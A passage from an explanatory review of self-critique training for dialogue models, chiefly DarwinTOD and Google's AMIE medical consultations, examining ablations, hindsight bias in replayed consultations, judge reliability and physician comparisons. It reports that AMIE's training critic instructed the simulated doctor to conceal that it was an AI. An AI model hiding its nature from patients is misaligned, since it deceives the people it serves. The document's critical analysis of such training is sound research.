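The balloon seller also has to learn its lessons again for the next product. Deng and colleagues call this impractical, since every new case needs several simulated conversations before the real one. Training a model on the results would avoid the repetition. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) gives a second reason for training, which is that the base model's strategic reasoning limits the gain while the weights stay fixed.

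*DarwinTOD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) handles task-oriented dialogue, in which a user wants to get something done, such as booking a hotel or finding a train. It leaves the model's weights unchanged but keeps a bank of written strategies, which it revises after each conversation and uses in later ones.

DarwinTOD divides the work among modules, each a language model with its own prompt. A tracker records what the user wants. A policy module chooses the next action, such as asking a question, searching the database or making a booking. A generator puts that action into words, and a simulated user reads the reply. Each module criticises the output of the module before it, then does its own job. For example, the policy module criticises the tracker's record before choosing an action. The system logs these criticisms and acts on them after the conversation ends, rather than sending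 work back for correction during it.

In one example, a user asks for recommended places in the east of town, and the policy module chooses to ask what type. The generator flags this as too vague, because the conversation also involves a hotel and a taxi. DarwinTOD then rewrites the policy module's strategy so that it always names the subject of a question, as in "What type of attraction are you interested in?" The new question is clearer, but the user had asked for a recommendation, and the critic might have suggested giving one.

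The bank starts with ten strategies for each module and subject, which a language model writes from little more than the subject's name. After each conversation, a model rates the strategies involved as helpful, neutral or harmful, and rewrites those that drew criticism or contributed to a failure. The system also merges strategies that are nearly the same and deletes the weakest. It ranks them by a fitness score:

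fitness = (helpful ratings − harmful ratings) / number of uses + 0.3 × newness.

Newness runs from 0 for the oldest strategy to 1 for the newest, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The chance of using a strategy rises exponentially with its fitness. A strategy that has always helped is about 2.7 times as likely to be used as an equally new one that has made no difference. Weaker strategies still get some use, so a single unfair critique doesn't eliminate them.

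A strategy can be rewritten hundreds of times. One strategy for trains and restaurants began as an abstract plan for dividing the policy module into parts. By the tenth version it contained a practical rule against asking how many people are travelling if the user only wants the timetable. The 201st version included an offer to relax the user's requirements when a search finds nothing. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, the final bank's strategies for the policy module, which decides what to do next, had gone through about 206 generations on average, while those for the generator, which phrases the reply, had gone through only 13.

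### What removing the parts did

Zhang and colleagues tested DarwinTOD on MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 written conversations between people about travel and local services. In the table, "right option" is how often the system found a suitable hotel, train or other item, and "all requests met" is how often it also supplied everything the user asked for. Word overlap compares its replies with the original human ones. All results are for Qwen3-8B.

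| Version | Right option | All requests met | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98.3 | 92.9 | 21.7 |
| Strategies chosen at random from the bank | 93.5 | 87.8 | 21.2 |
| No critiques between modules | 82.8 | 77.8 | 18.7 |
| One agent in place of the modules | 78.0 | 78.0 | 17.5 |
| No evolution of strategies | 75.3 | 71.0 | 19.2 |

The system fully met 15 percentage points more requests with critiques than without them, a much larger difference than any in the balloon game. This may partly reflect the number of rewrites rather than the content of the criticism, because without critiques the system revises a strategy only after a failed conversation and so has far fewer chances to rewrite. A version with random or irrelevant critiques, like the random tips for the balloon seller, would have separated the two effects.

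The version without evolution also uses a single hand-written strategy for each module, with no advice specific to hotels or trains, so part of its deficit may come from a poorer starting point. A fairer baseline would freeze the bank as the system first wrote it. The researchers report that scores rose over successive generations with every model they tried, which is better evidence that the revisions helped.

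In these main tests, the user's lines come from the recorded conversations, and the simulated user only criticises. If DarwinTOD asks a better question than the original human assistant did, the user's next line still answers the original question. The tests can therefore miss much of the benefit of steering a conversation well and the harm of steering it badly.

DarwinTOD also doesn't normally replay a conversation to test whether a rewritten strategy would have made it succeed. In one variant that did, the share of fully met requests rose from 92.9% to 95.6%, but the checks made processing take about eleven times as long.

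In a separate study with live conversations, ten evaluators each completed 30 booking tasks while the system kept evolving. Success rose from 89.10% in the first half to 92.61% in the second, and the average conversation shortened from 11.88 turns to 9.44. The evaluators may have learned to use the system better, and no group used a frozen version for comparison. A similar test with 500 fully simulated conversations also showed improvement. Simulated users don't learn from practice, but that test had no frozen version either.

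The published numbers have a more basic problem. In seven of the nine reduced versions that Zhang and colleagues tested, the second score is almost exactly 94% of the first, and word overlap is 22.6% of the first. DarwinTOD's lead over an earlier system on the same Llama model was exactly 2.08 points on the first score and 1.93 on the second, whether the systems had 5%, 10%, 20% or all of the training data. Separate measurements almost never line up like this. The user study also had 150 live conversations in each half, and neither 89.10% nor 92.61% corresponds to a whole number of successes. The figures need an explanation or an independent replication before they are good evidence that the critiques worked.

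## How Google's AMIE generated, criticised and replayed medical consultations

AMIE added training to the kind of replay used in the balloon game. Google's researchers fine-tuned the model on the replayed consultations, then repeated the process with the new model. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) gave a fuller account than the first report of January 2024. It appeared in *Nature*, which also published the prompts and the reviewers' comments. AMIE ran on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023 that is far behind current ones.

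### Inventing the patients

In the first round of fine-tuning, the researchers trained PaLM 2 on 11,450 medical exam questions, 89,027 of the real transcripts and a few small sets of expert answers and summaries. The resulting model then generated the first simulated consultations.

Each simulated patient started as the name of a medical condition. A search engine supplied 60 web passages, 20 each on who gets the condition, what its symptoms are and how doctors treat it. PaLM 2 removed the irrelevant ones, and AMIE wrote a vignette from the rest. Each vignette included the symptoms, the diagnosis, a treatment plan and the patient's questions for the doctor.

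A language model that generates patients from its training alone may keep assigning the same disease to the same kind of person. One reviewer was surprised that AMIE's vignettes didn't show the extreme demographic biases that another study had found in GPT-4. In their reply, Tu and colleagues credited the web passages, which supplied a range of plausible patients for each condition, but left a full evaluation of bias to future work.

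In each iteration, AMIE held four consultations for each of 613 common conditions and two for each of 4,617 less common ones, or 11,686 in total. The less common conditions accounted for 79% of these consultations, whereas most of a family doctor's patients have common complaints or no disease. Another reviewer thought the study's greatest limitation was that it seemed to assume every patient is ill, since well over 80% of the work on new symptoms in primary care is ruling disease out. Tu and colleagues responded by adding ten test cases, mostly of people with no new disease, but all the training vignettes still started from a condition.

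### The simulated consultation

The doctor, the patient and a moderator were three copies of AMIE with different prompts. The doctor always opened with "So, how can I help you today?" Its prompt stated that it knew nothing about the patient in advance and limited it to two questions per turn. The patient's prompt contained the vignette and instructions to answer honestly and ask any questions it had. The moderator kept checking whether the conversation was over. The conversation could end once the doctor had given a diagnosis and a treatment plan and the patient had no questions left, or when either said goodbye.

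This rule favours doctors who reach a conclusion, even though some patients need a physical examination or a blood test first. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that expecting a diagnosis and a plan from a text chat may be unrealistic for some conditions.

The generated consultations averaged 21 turns, compared with about 150 in the real transcripts. A reviewer suspected that such short conversations might be misleading training material. Tu and colleagues replied that the real conversations took place face to face, with more back and forth, while AMIE was meant for focused text chat. Human doctors who later consulted with patient actors by text also averaged about 20 turns, although those sessions were limited to 20 minutes.

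### A critic that knew the diagnosis

A fourth copy of AMIE served as the critic. It received the transcript, the full vignette and the correct diagnosis, and its prompt asked for suggestions that would help the doctor meet four criteria:

1. Respond to the patient's latest questions or comments concisely, with empathy and professionalism.
2. Ask no more than one or two questions per reply, and don't ask for information the patient has already given.
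3. Don't reveal that the doctor is an AI chatbot. Keep the replies natural and accurate, and encourage the patient to continue.
4. Ask enough questions to identify at least two likely diagnoses, then ask targeted questions that lead towards the correct one and offer the right treatment.

The rule against revealing that AMIE was an AI suited the later study, in which the patient actors were not supposed to know whether they were talking to AMIE or a human doctor. A medical service for real patients would presumably need to train its model to disclose that it is an AI.

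The fourth criterion calls for at least two likely diagnoses, but each vignette contained only one. When a reviewer asked where the others came from, Tu and colleagues said that the critic had to infer them, and that they considered its inferences generally reasonable because AMIE was good at diagnosis. But the critic had the same medical knowledge as the doctor, and its extra information covered only the correct diagnosis, not the dangerous alternatives.

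After the critique, the doctor saw the same patient again with the previous dialogue and the critic's suggestions in its prompt, while the patient started afresh. This cycle ran twice, turning the first consultation y₀ into y₁ and then y₂. Tu and colleagues say the improvement was limited by how well they could describe a good consultation to the critic, how useful its feedback was, and how well AMIE could act on it.

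### One patient, seen twice

The supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025) gives one example case, with a single round of feedback. The patient is a 55-year-old data entry clerk who has had numbness and tingling in four fingers of her right hand for three months. The symptoms are worse at night and when she types. She also has high blood pressure and an underactive thyroid. The diagnosis is carpal tunnel syndrome, a squeezed nerve in the wrist.

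| First consultation | Critic's suggestion | Second consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Says it understands her concern | Offer brief reassurance early on | Uses the critic's suggested sentence word for word |
| Asks whether she has noticed any weakness | Ask which fingers are weak | Asks which fingers are weak |
| Asks about neck pain | Ask whether moving the neck changes the symptoms | Asks this |
| Names carpal tunnel syndrome and a nerve problem in the neck | Mention other possibilities, such as a trapped nerve at the elbow | Names carpal tunnel syndrome and the elbow problem |
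| Recommends a splint, ibuprofen and a check of her workstation | Explain when or why each one helps | Recommends the same three with explanations |
| Advises an in-person visit if she doesn't improve in four to six weeks | None | Doesn't give this advice |

The doctor followed every suggestion, so this case shows none of the resistance to feedback that Jiang and colleagues found in mathematics. The doctor's questions and explanations also became more specific. But the suggested reassurance was "These are concerning symptoms, but we'll work together to figure this out", and a patient may well find the first half alarming.

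The last row shows the more serious change. The researchers note that the critic should have asked the doctor to make an in-person evaluation the main recommendation, to gauge severity and rule out more worrying causes. The first consultation mentioned such a visit as a fallback, but the second left it out. The critic had not specified which parts to keep, so a new consultation could drop good advice along with bad.

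The critic also missed other problems. In the first consultation, the doctor asked three numbered questions in one turn, which broke the second criterion. The patient said she took lisinopril for her blood pressure. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, taken with lisinopril, harm the kidneys. The doctor didn't warn her about this in either consultation, and the critic only suggested explaining that such painkillers are for flare-ups.

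The simulated patient's first message contained nearly every symptom in the vignette, which left the doctor little to discover. When the doctor asked about weakness, the patient said she had trouble gripping things and had dropped them a few times. The vignette mentions no weakness, so the model must have made this up. The added symptom fits the diagnosis, but it shows that a leading question can prompt the model to invent the symptom being asked about.

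### From consultations to training data

Before training, the researchers discarded consultations in which the doctor did not produce an accurate differential diagnosis. They could check this automatically because each vignette contained the answer. One reviewer had expected a system that relied so heavily on its own judgment to "go off the rails", and Tu and colleagues cited this filter as part of the reason it hadn't. The filter is AMIE's closest equivalent to the final score in Go. The figure of 11,686 is the number of consultations generated, so the number used for training was presumably lower.

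The critic could leak the correct diagnosis to the doctor, which weakens the filter. In the illustration, the critique names carpal tunnel syndrome and praises the doctor for distinguishing it from other causes. If the first diagnosis had been wrong, a critic following the fourth criterion would have had good reason to hint at the right one. The second consultation could then pass the filter even if the doctor's questions had uncovered nothing new. A correct diagnosis also doesn't show that the treatment was safe, so the filter would have passed the ibuprofen advice too.

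The model learned from the remaining consultations one turn at a time. From each dialogue, the researchers randomly picked an average of three doctor turns and three patient turns, each at least 30 characters long. The model learned to produce each chosen turn from the conversation up to that point. The input also included the vignette for patient turns, but for doctor turns it included only a general instruction and the conversation.

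This yields about 35,000 doctor turns per iteration before filtering. Because the researchers chose turns at random, a polite acknowledgement could count as much in training as the question that led to the diagnosis. They also kept training on the real transcripts, which outnumbered the simulated consultations from one iteration by 7.6 to 1. Unless they gave the simulated consultations extra weight, the critic had never reviewed most of the dialogue AMIE learned from.

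### Revising replies to live patients

With live patients, AMIE used a separate procedure with three steps before each reply:

1. **Analyse.** AMIE summarised the patient's symptoms and history, drew up a current differential diagnosis and listed the information still missing. It also assessed how confident it was and how urgent the case might be.
2. **Draft.** It wrote a reply with questions aimed at the missing information. If it was confident, it presented the differential diagnosis, and if necessary it recommended immediate action such as going to an emergency room.
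3. **Revise.** It rewrote the draft to remove factual errors about the patient and needless repetition, show empathy and improve the format.

A reviewer thought the last two steps might be in the wrong order. Tu and colleagues replied that a draft could contain anything from poor formatting to invented facts, and that the third step let the model check the draft before sending it.

The third step works like the rewriting stage of Self-Refine, but uses fixed criteria instead of a new critique. It can stop AMIE from asking the same thing twice, but its criteria give little guidance on which question to ask next. That decision depends on the first step's list of missing information, which serves much the same purpose as PsyProbe's gap scores. The published prompt for the simulated doctor contains no such list. In the headache case, writing down "unknown whether anyone else at home is ill" might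 prompt the right question even if the fine-tuned model wouldn't have asked it without that note.

### The hindsight problem

The replay may teach AMIE to imitate questions without having the knowledge that prompted them. This is an inference from the published design, and Tu and colleagues report no test of it.

Suppose the man with morning headaches is a simulated patient, and the doctor learns only near the end of the first consultation that his wife has headaches too. In the replay, the doctor asks about her immediately. The doctor already knows the answer from the first consultation, so the question shows less judgment than it seems to. Fine-tuning then trains the model to answer the man's opening message with the question about his wife, without including the earlier consultation.

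Let h be the conversation so far, m the doctor's memory of earlier rounds, including the critique, and a the doctor's next turn. The replayed doctor produces a with probability P(a | h, m). The model in training sees h but not m, so the best it can do is match the average over all the memories that might accompany the same conversation:

P(a | h) = Σₘ P(m | h) × P(a | h, m).

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies a student model that learns from a copy of itself with extra information. It proves that if the copy's choices depend on that information, the student can't fully match them, however much it trains.

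The average can be a poor guide to what a doctor should ask. Suppose 100 simulated patients open with the same headache and five of them have carbon monoxide poisoning. If the replayed doctors ask about other people in the house only in those five cases, the trained model will learn to ask that question in about 5% of such consultations. A careful doctor would ask nearly everyone, because the question takes seconds and carbon monoxide can be fatal. A doctor who already knows the diagnosis also has less need for broad questions that distinguish between diseases, so the training data may contain too few of them.

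In the carpal tunnel case, for example, the patient opens the second consultation by describing numbness, tingling and pain, and the doctor immediately asks which fingers are weak, although she hasn't mentioned weakness this time. The simulated patient then names four weak fingers, which hides the mistake. A model trained on the doctor's question could start assuming symptoms its patients never reported.

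Research on reasoning tasks suggests that such hidden knowledge can matter a great deal. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) uses the term "privileged information" for anything available to a model during training but not when it is in use, including hindsight about its own failures. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, a small model continuing from failed attempts at a problem recovered the right answer in 37% of cases unaided, 61% when also given the final answer and 77% when given the full worked solution. Unrelated text didn't help. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, notes that a teacher that already knows the answer stops hesitating. Hesitation is useful in a medical interview because it leads to another question.

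Hindsight may also help. If many patients with a similar complaint turn out to need the same question, the average preserves it, and the model learns a sensible habit that it might not have found alone. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that trains a model with hidden information alongside a version without it, so that the second version learns the first's behaviour. AMIE's training was simpler, since it only imitated finished dialogues. AMIE later gathered information about as well as human doctors, but that doesn't show whether hindsight did some harm or none. A direct test would train one model on successful first consultations and another on replays, then compare how often each asks new patients about dangerous causes.

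Google changed the process for a later version of AMIE that follows patients over several visits. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) describes a related problem in the original training dialogues, which included follow-up visits but no record of earlier ones. The researchers had a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, summarise what the doctor would already have known, and added the summary to the training prompt. This summary is the missing m in the notation above. The same fix wouldn't work for AMIE's replays, because a doctor meeting a real patient for the first time has no earlier consultation to remember.

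The later version still learned from the original dialogues, both real and simulated, after Gemini had rewritten them. The researchers also added new dialogues. Gemini outlines each visit, including what the doctor will learn and conclude, and then writes the whole conversation in one go, instead of two copies of a model talking to each other. It then evaluates and revises the result, much as Self-Refine does. This method is more efficient, but it could make the problem of hindsight worse, because Gemini already has the outcome when it writes the doctor's questions. A further stage of reinforcement learning may help, since the doctor model there writes its own replies and a separate model scores them.

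The new process also rejects dialogues in which the doctor uses information the patient hasn't given, or offers a diagnosis without taking enough history, except in emergencies. The first rule should catch the question about weak fingers. Neither rule would catch the early question about the wife's headaches, which assumes nothing about her and would be a good question from any doctor.

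## What the AMIE studies show about the value of the critic

Google's researchers tested AMIE's critic directly in only one small experiment, described in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. AMIE's best-known study, a comparison with 20 primary care physicians, tested the finished system, so it provides much less evidence about the critic. An experiment on AMIE's 2026 successor compared a model with and without critic-based training and found mixed results.

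### The before-and-after test

Tu and colleagues compared 1,142 simulated consultations about common conditions before and after one round of criticism. AMIE itself rated both versions on four criteria from a British clinical examination for doctors: showing empathy, seeking and addressing the patient's concerns, maintaining the patient's welfare, and confirming that the patient has understood. On average, the revised consultations scored higher on all four, and AMIE preferred them more often than the originals. The researchers chart these preferences but do not report the size of the gain or a significance test in the text.

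The improvement in the second consultation may not have come from the critique, because the doctor also remembered the first one. Repeating the consultation with that memory but without the critique would have shown how much of the improvement came from seeing the same patient twice.

The test also covered only the first of the two rounds of criticism used in training, and it left out the rarer conditions, which were the subject of most of the simulated consultations.

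The choice of criteria matters more. The critic's first instruction was to help the doctor show empathy, so a higher empathy score partly shows that the doctor followed the critic's feedback. None of the four criteria measures whether the doctor asked the right questions or reached the right diagnosis. A judge rating empathy could reasonably prefer the second carpal tunnel consultation, even though it dropped the advice to see a doctor in person.

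### Whether AMIE was a competent judge

To turn AMIE into a judge, the researchers first gave it consultations that people had rated from 1 to 5 and prompted it to list the good and bad parts of each one and explain the rating. They then put five of these examples, one for each point on the scale, into a prompt with AMIE's explanations and had AMIE rate a new consultation. This worked better than giving AMIE the examples without explanations, or no examples.

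In the first version of the paper, Tu and colleagues wrote that these ratings were in "good alignment" with those of human raters. When a reviewer asked what that meant, they answered with a measure called rank-order agreement. They used 159 pairs of consultations from the physician study. In each pair, the same patient actor had presented the same case to AMIE and to a human doctor. Three specialists rated both consultations, and their median ratings determined whether AMIE had done better, equally well or worse. Rank-order agreement is the share of pairs in which the judge reached the same result.

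| Criterion | AMIE as judge | Individual specialists | Guessing each result as often as it occurs | Always giving the commonest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing empathy | 76.1% | 73.0% | 58.9% | 71–75% |
| Addressing concerns | 69.2% | 70.0% | 54.5% | 65–71% |
| Maintaining welfare | 67.9% | 66.5% | 51.5% | 59–68% |
| Confirming understanding | 77.4% | 71.7% | 54.3% | 65–71% |

The first four columns come from the researchers' reply. In their comparison, AMIE agreed with the specialists' median about as well as a single specialist did, and much better than guessing would.

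The last column follows from the guessing column by arithmetic, and it makes AMIE look less impressive. If the three results occur in proportions p₁, p₂ and p₃, then guessing each one as often as it occurs succeeds with probability

p₁² + p₂² + p₃².

For empathy this comes to 0.589, which is possible only if the most common result accounted for 71 to 75% of the pairs. A judge that always gave that result would have agreed with the specialists equally often. AMIE did clearly better than such a judge on confirming understanding and slightly better on empathy, but it may have done no better on the other two criteria.

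Individual specialists did no better, even though each had helped set the median they were compared with. The difficulty may therefore lie in the criteria rather than in AMIE. But matching one specialist is a low standard here. The researchers also chose AMIE's judging prompt by comparing several prompts on these same 159 pairs, which probably inflates its result slightly.

A more serious problem is that the judge was checked against specialists on pairs that compared AMIE with physicians. AMIE wrote longer and more structured replies than the physicians, so a judge could often have matched the specialists by recognising AMIE's style. In the before-and-after test, the same model wrote both consultations, and the differences were presumably smaller. Tu and colleagues report no specialist ratings of those pairs. Ratings of a few dozen would have shown whether specialists also preferred the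 revised versions.

Google's later work on AMIE shows how far a model's preferences can differ from an expert's. In the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Gemini 1.5 Pro compared a model's treatment plans with experts' reference plans. Its average preference for the model's plans ranged from 75 to 95%, depending on the method that produced them. The researchers attribute this partly to automatic judges' known tendency to favour machine-written text, and they also acknowledge a bias towards longer answers. The bias towards machine-written text should mostly cancel out when AMIE compares two of its own consultations, but the bias towards length would not if the critique led the doctor to add reassurance and explanations.

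A different model judged diagnoses. Med-PaLM 2, a Google model for answering medical questions, received one diagnosis from a list and the correct answer, and had to say whether they matched. Its agreement with the specialists, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.555. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

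The correction is important because most entries on a list of ten possible diagnoses are wrong. If each rater accepted 10% of entries, the raters would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), and a kappa of 0.555 would correspond to observed agreement of 92%. By convention, 0.555 counts as "moderate".

Med-PaLM 2's errors were large enough to affect some conclusions. When specialists judged the diagnoses, the first on AMIE's list was correct significantly more often than the first on the physicians' lists. In Med-PaLM 2's ratings, AMIE's lead was significant only when more than three diagnoses from each list were counted.

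### What the comparison with physicians measured

The physician study followed the format of a clinical examination in which actors play patients. Tu and colleagues recruited 20 primary care physicians and 20 patient actors, half of each group from Canada and half from India. The actors presented 159 written cases by text chat, each once to AMIE and once to a physician, in random order. Each chat lasted no more than 20 minutes, and the researchers did not tell the actors whether they were talking to AMIE or a physician. Afterwards the actors rated the conversation, and three specialists per case rated the transcript, the list of diagnoses and the treatment plan.

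AMIE scored significantly higher than the physicians on 30 of the specialists' 32 criteria and 25 of the actors' 26. It included the correct diagnosis more often than the physicians, whether the specialists counted only the first entry on its list or all ten. The physicians listed 5.36 diagnoses on average, and AMIE still included the correct one more often when the researchers shortened its lists to match. In the 2024 preprint, which covered 149 cases, Tu and colleagues had reported that AMIE did better on 28 of the specialists' 32 criteria and 24 of the actors' 26. Between the two versions, they added ten cases and raised the number of specialists per case from one to three.

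The conditions favoured AMIE in some ways. The physicians weren't used to consulting by live text chat and had only two practice sessions. AMIE's longer replies may have looked more caring because they seemed to have taken more time. The researchers describe the actors as giving a lay view, but the actors were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners. They may also have guessed when they were talking to AMIE. When a reviewer suggested asking them, the researchers said this was beyond the study's scope, but that they expected the actors could often have told the difference.

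The study has a more basic limitation as evidence about the critic, because it compared the whole AMIE system with human doctors. Besides the critic, AMIE had PaLM 2's general knowledge, training on exam questions and real transcripts, and reasoning steps before each reply. It could have beaten the physicians even if the critic had contributed nothing or had made it slightly worse.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' consultations and asked it for differential diagnoses. Its lists were about as accurate as those it had made from its own consultations, and both were significantly more accurate than the physicians' lists. AMIE therefore seems to have gathered information about as well as the physicians and interpreted it better. Med-PaLM 2 scored the lists, so small differences could have gone unnoticed.

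The researchers also truncated the conversations at various points. AMIE and the physicians had both obtained most of the information they needed within the first ten turns, and neither was faster. The use of actors may partly explain this result. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that actors may describe their symptoms with more structure and detail than real patients do, which would leave less for a good interviewer to uncover.

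These results don't fit well with the idea that the critic explains AMIE's success. Most of the critic's instructions concerned the interview, yet AMIE only matched the physicians at gathering information. It did better than them at diagnosis, which doesn't require an interview. Tu and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models produced more complete lists of diagnoses than doctors did from the same written information. The critic may have contributed more to AMIE's high scores for communication, but AMIE's longer replies and the live revision step could also explain them.

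The critic could still have been important. An untrained model might have interviewed much worse than the physicians, in which case matching them would be a considerable achievement. The replays also gave AMIE practice in diagnosis. To measure the critic's effect, the researchers would have needed a version of AMIE trained without the loop, and they report none. They did have a suitable model, because the first round of fine-tuning used no simulated consultations. Testing that model on the same cases would have measured the benefit of all the simulated training. Training another model on the first consultations instead of the replays would have isolated the critic's contribution. Google's later clinic study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show the critic's effect either.

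### Why the loop did not "go off the rails"

Peter Szolovits, a computer scientist at MIT who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, thought the loop was the key to AMIE's performance and was surprised that it worked. One model played the doctor, patient, moderator and critic, and he had expected such a system to "go off the rails" and get worse. This was a reasonable fear, because copies of one model can easily miss the same problem. In the carpal tunnel case, the doctor gave advice about ibuprofen without warning about combining it with lisinopril, the patient didn't ask about it and the critic didn't object.

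Tu and colleagues gave two reasons in their reply besides the filter based on known diagnoses. Clinicians on the team had chosen the critic's softer criteria, such as empathy and professionalism, and AMIE's ratings had agreed well with those of human raters when it was used as a judge.

The argument from the filter is convincing for the diagnosis, because the filter would normally catch a wrong one even if the doctor, the patient and the critic all drifted towards it. Web searches also supplied facts for the vignettes, and continued training on real transcripts probably helped to keep the model stable. But everything other than the diagnosis still depended on the judgment of the critic, which was AMIE itself.

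The reply also explains why the loop should have been stable, but does not show that it was. The only evidence is the final comparison with physicians, and the model could have outperformed them even if the loop had improved it in the first round and damaged it in the next two. Scores for each round of fine-tuning would have answered Szolovits more directly, but the paper does not include them. He was nevertheless satisfied with the revisions and recommended publication.

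In his report, he credits the loop with AMIE's excellent performance, but he also notes that the advantage seems to come from diagnosis rather than history-taking. Both could be true if the simulated consultations mainly taught AMIE to diagnose, but the published experiments can't confirm that.

### Patients who weren't ill, and patients with poor English

The reviewer who objected that AMIE seemed to assume every patient was ill was worried that people might use it as they use ChatGPT, come away believing they had a serious disease, and demand tests they didn't need. In response, Tu and colleagues added ten cases. Nine were people with no new disease, such as someone whose constipation had already cleared up, and the tenth was a patient whose known acid reflux had returned and was causing chest pain. AMIE again did better than the physicians, but with only ten cases the difference wasn't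 significant.

Three of the original 149 cases also involved no disease, including one person who had consumed too much caffeine. That brings the total to 12 of 159, or 7.5%, far below the reviewer's figure of over 80% for primary care. If AMIE needlessly alarmed one in ten healthy people, the study would be expected to contain about one false alarm. Among 1,000 patients of whom 800 were healthy, there would be about 80.

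The main measure of accuracy might not detect a false alarm, because it counts a list of diagnoses as correct if the right answer appears high enough on it. A list that began with "resolved constipation" and continued with nine diseases would count as correct. The specialists did rate whether AMIE was right to refer patients for a video or in-person appointment, marking down both needless and missed referrals. This and avoiding invented facts were the only two criteria on which AMIE did not significantly outperform the physicians.

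More test cases would measure this problem but not fix it. Because every training vignette started from a medical condition, there was rarely, if ever, a case where the critic's correct feedback to the doctor was that the patient was fine and needed only reassurance.

The same reviewer asked about patients who have trouble reading, writing or giving a clear history. Tu and colleagues responded by simulating seven versions of the patient in each case: normal, angry and rude, chatty, sensitive, worried, prone to exaggeration, and poor at English. AMIE's diagnostic accuracy held up fairly well with the first six and fell more noticeably with the last. They initially reported this only in their reply to the reviewer, who agreed to accept the paper only if they included it. The published version states that AMIE has "significant difficulty" with such patients.

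Their explanation is that these patients may not convey precise and relevant information. The simulation may also cause part of the drop, because a language model imitating poor English may be vaguer than a real person who knows few words but chooses them carefully. Still, a good doctor would notice the difficulty, ask shorter questions and check the answers.

A critic could teach a model to adapt to the patient's language, but only if the training consultations include patients who have trouble communicating. AMIE's training patients had no instructions to misunderstand, ramble or struggle for words, and none of the critic's criteria mentioned such adaptation. The loop was therefore unlikely to correct this weakness, even with more rounds.

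### What the 2026 version kept and changed

Google's disease-management version of AMIE, which appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, still uses vignettes based on web searches, a cycle of criticism and revision, and automatic filtering. But a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, now learns from dialogues that Gemini 1.5 Pro has written and revised, so AMIE no longer criticises itself. This is closer to training on a stronger model's output than to self-improvement. It reduces the risk that worried Szolovits, although the writer and the critic still share their blind spots.

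The new critic fills in a form, listing good and bad points under four headings (communication, teaching, clinical management and clinical reasoning) and answering several yes-or-no questions. One is whether the doctor could have inferred the diagnosis from what the patient had said, which should catch some of the hindsight that the old replays allowed. The revision instructions also include returning the dialogue unchanged if the critique finds no problems, an option the old loop didn't have.

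In the supplement's example, however, the critic finds a fault under every heading. The patient, Javier, is a child who may have a muscle disease, and the doctor has recommended a biopsy. The critic criticizes the doctor for not recommending specific treatments, then explains that this isn't possible until there is a diagnosis. Giving the critic a space for faults under each heading may well encourage it to invent them, and a reviser that followed this comment could only make the consultation worse.

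Other changes address criticisms of the first version. The filter now rejects dialogues in which the doctor fails to distinguish healthy patients from ill ones, although the new vignettes still start from a condition. In an example of a rewritten real transcript, the doctor first introduces itself as AMIE, a medical language model, whereas the old critic told it to conceal that it was an AI.

According to the peer review file of *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026), AMIE was at least non-inferior to 21 primary care physicians across 100 multi-visit cases. Nature Asia (2026) reports that it also outperformed physicians on difficult medication questions. As before, these comparisons test the whole system rather than the critic alone.

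### The 2026 model with and without its training

The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* also contains the comparison the first AMIE paper lacked, though only in simulation. The researchers ran the 100 cases, with three visits each, on Gemini 1.5 Flash before and after its training as AMIE, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer general model with no AMIE training. Each model ran both with a basic prompt and with "reasoning steps", intermediate calls in which the model updates its notes on the patient before replying. Gemini 2.5 Flash also played the patients and judged the results. The table gives the percentage of the 300 visits it rated favourably.

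| Version | Asking about family history | Most probable diagnosis | Management plan | Referring patients on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, basic prompt | 64.3 | 87.7 | 77.7 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, reasoning steps | 82.7 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 93.3 |
| Trained as AMIE, basic prompt | 82.0 | 87.3 | 69.7 | 85.0 |
| Trained as AMIE, reasoning steps | 87.3 | 90.0 | 75.7 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, basic prompt | 95.0 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 98.0 |

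With a basic prompt, training made the model much better at asking about family history and also improved its questions about medication and past illnesses. The most probable diagnosis hardly changed, but the management plans and referral decisions got worse. The researchers acknowledge this trade-off and suggest that training may have weakened the model's general ability to follow instructions. They still chose the trained model for the study with patient actors because they considered good conversation crucial there.

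The full system in that study also had a separate component that planned treatment from clinical guidelines. Even with this component and the reasoning steps, the trained model produced appropriate management plans in 72.3% of visits, compared with 79.0% for the untrained model. The trained model scored higher on family history, at 90.0% compared with 84.7%.

Adding reasoning steps to the untrained model raised its family history score by about as much as training did, and also improved its management plans. A developer who cares about both therefore has reason to try better prompts before training on criticised dialogues. Unlike training, though, the reasoning steps require extra computation at every turn.

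The experiment doesn't isolate the critic's effect. The training also included rewritten transcripts, exam questions and reinforcement learning from the preferences of doctors and a language model, and any of these could have caused the gains or the losses. But the experiment shows that a model can get better at interviewing patients while getting worse at managing disease. The before-and-after test of the first AMIE, which used four criteria for communication, would not have revealed such a loss.

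Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than either version of the older model on almost everything, but these results need caution because it also rated its own consultations and simulated the patients. It led the trained model by 25 points on management plans, which is probably too much for bias towards its own consultations to explain alone, though only human raters could settle that. If the lead is real, changing to a newer model helped far more than training the old one. The newer model also left less for a critic to improve, since only 5% of its management plans were rated unfavourably.

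## When scores rise and quality does not

AMIE both critiqued and judged its own simulated consultations, which can raise scores without improving quality. Researchers have shown this with essays, translations and mathematics, where they could compare a model's scores with human marks or a known answer. There is less evidence from conversations, but recent medical experiments show some of the same faults.

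### Essays that pleased only their judge

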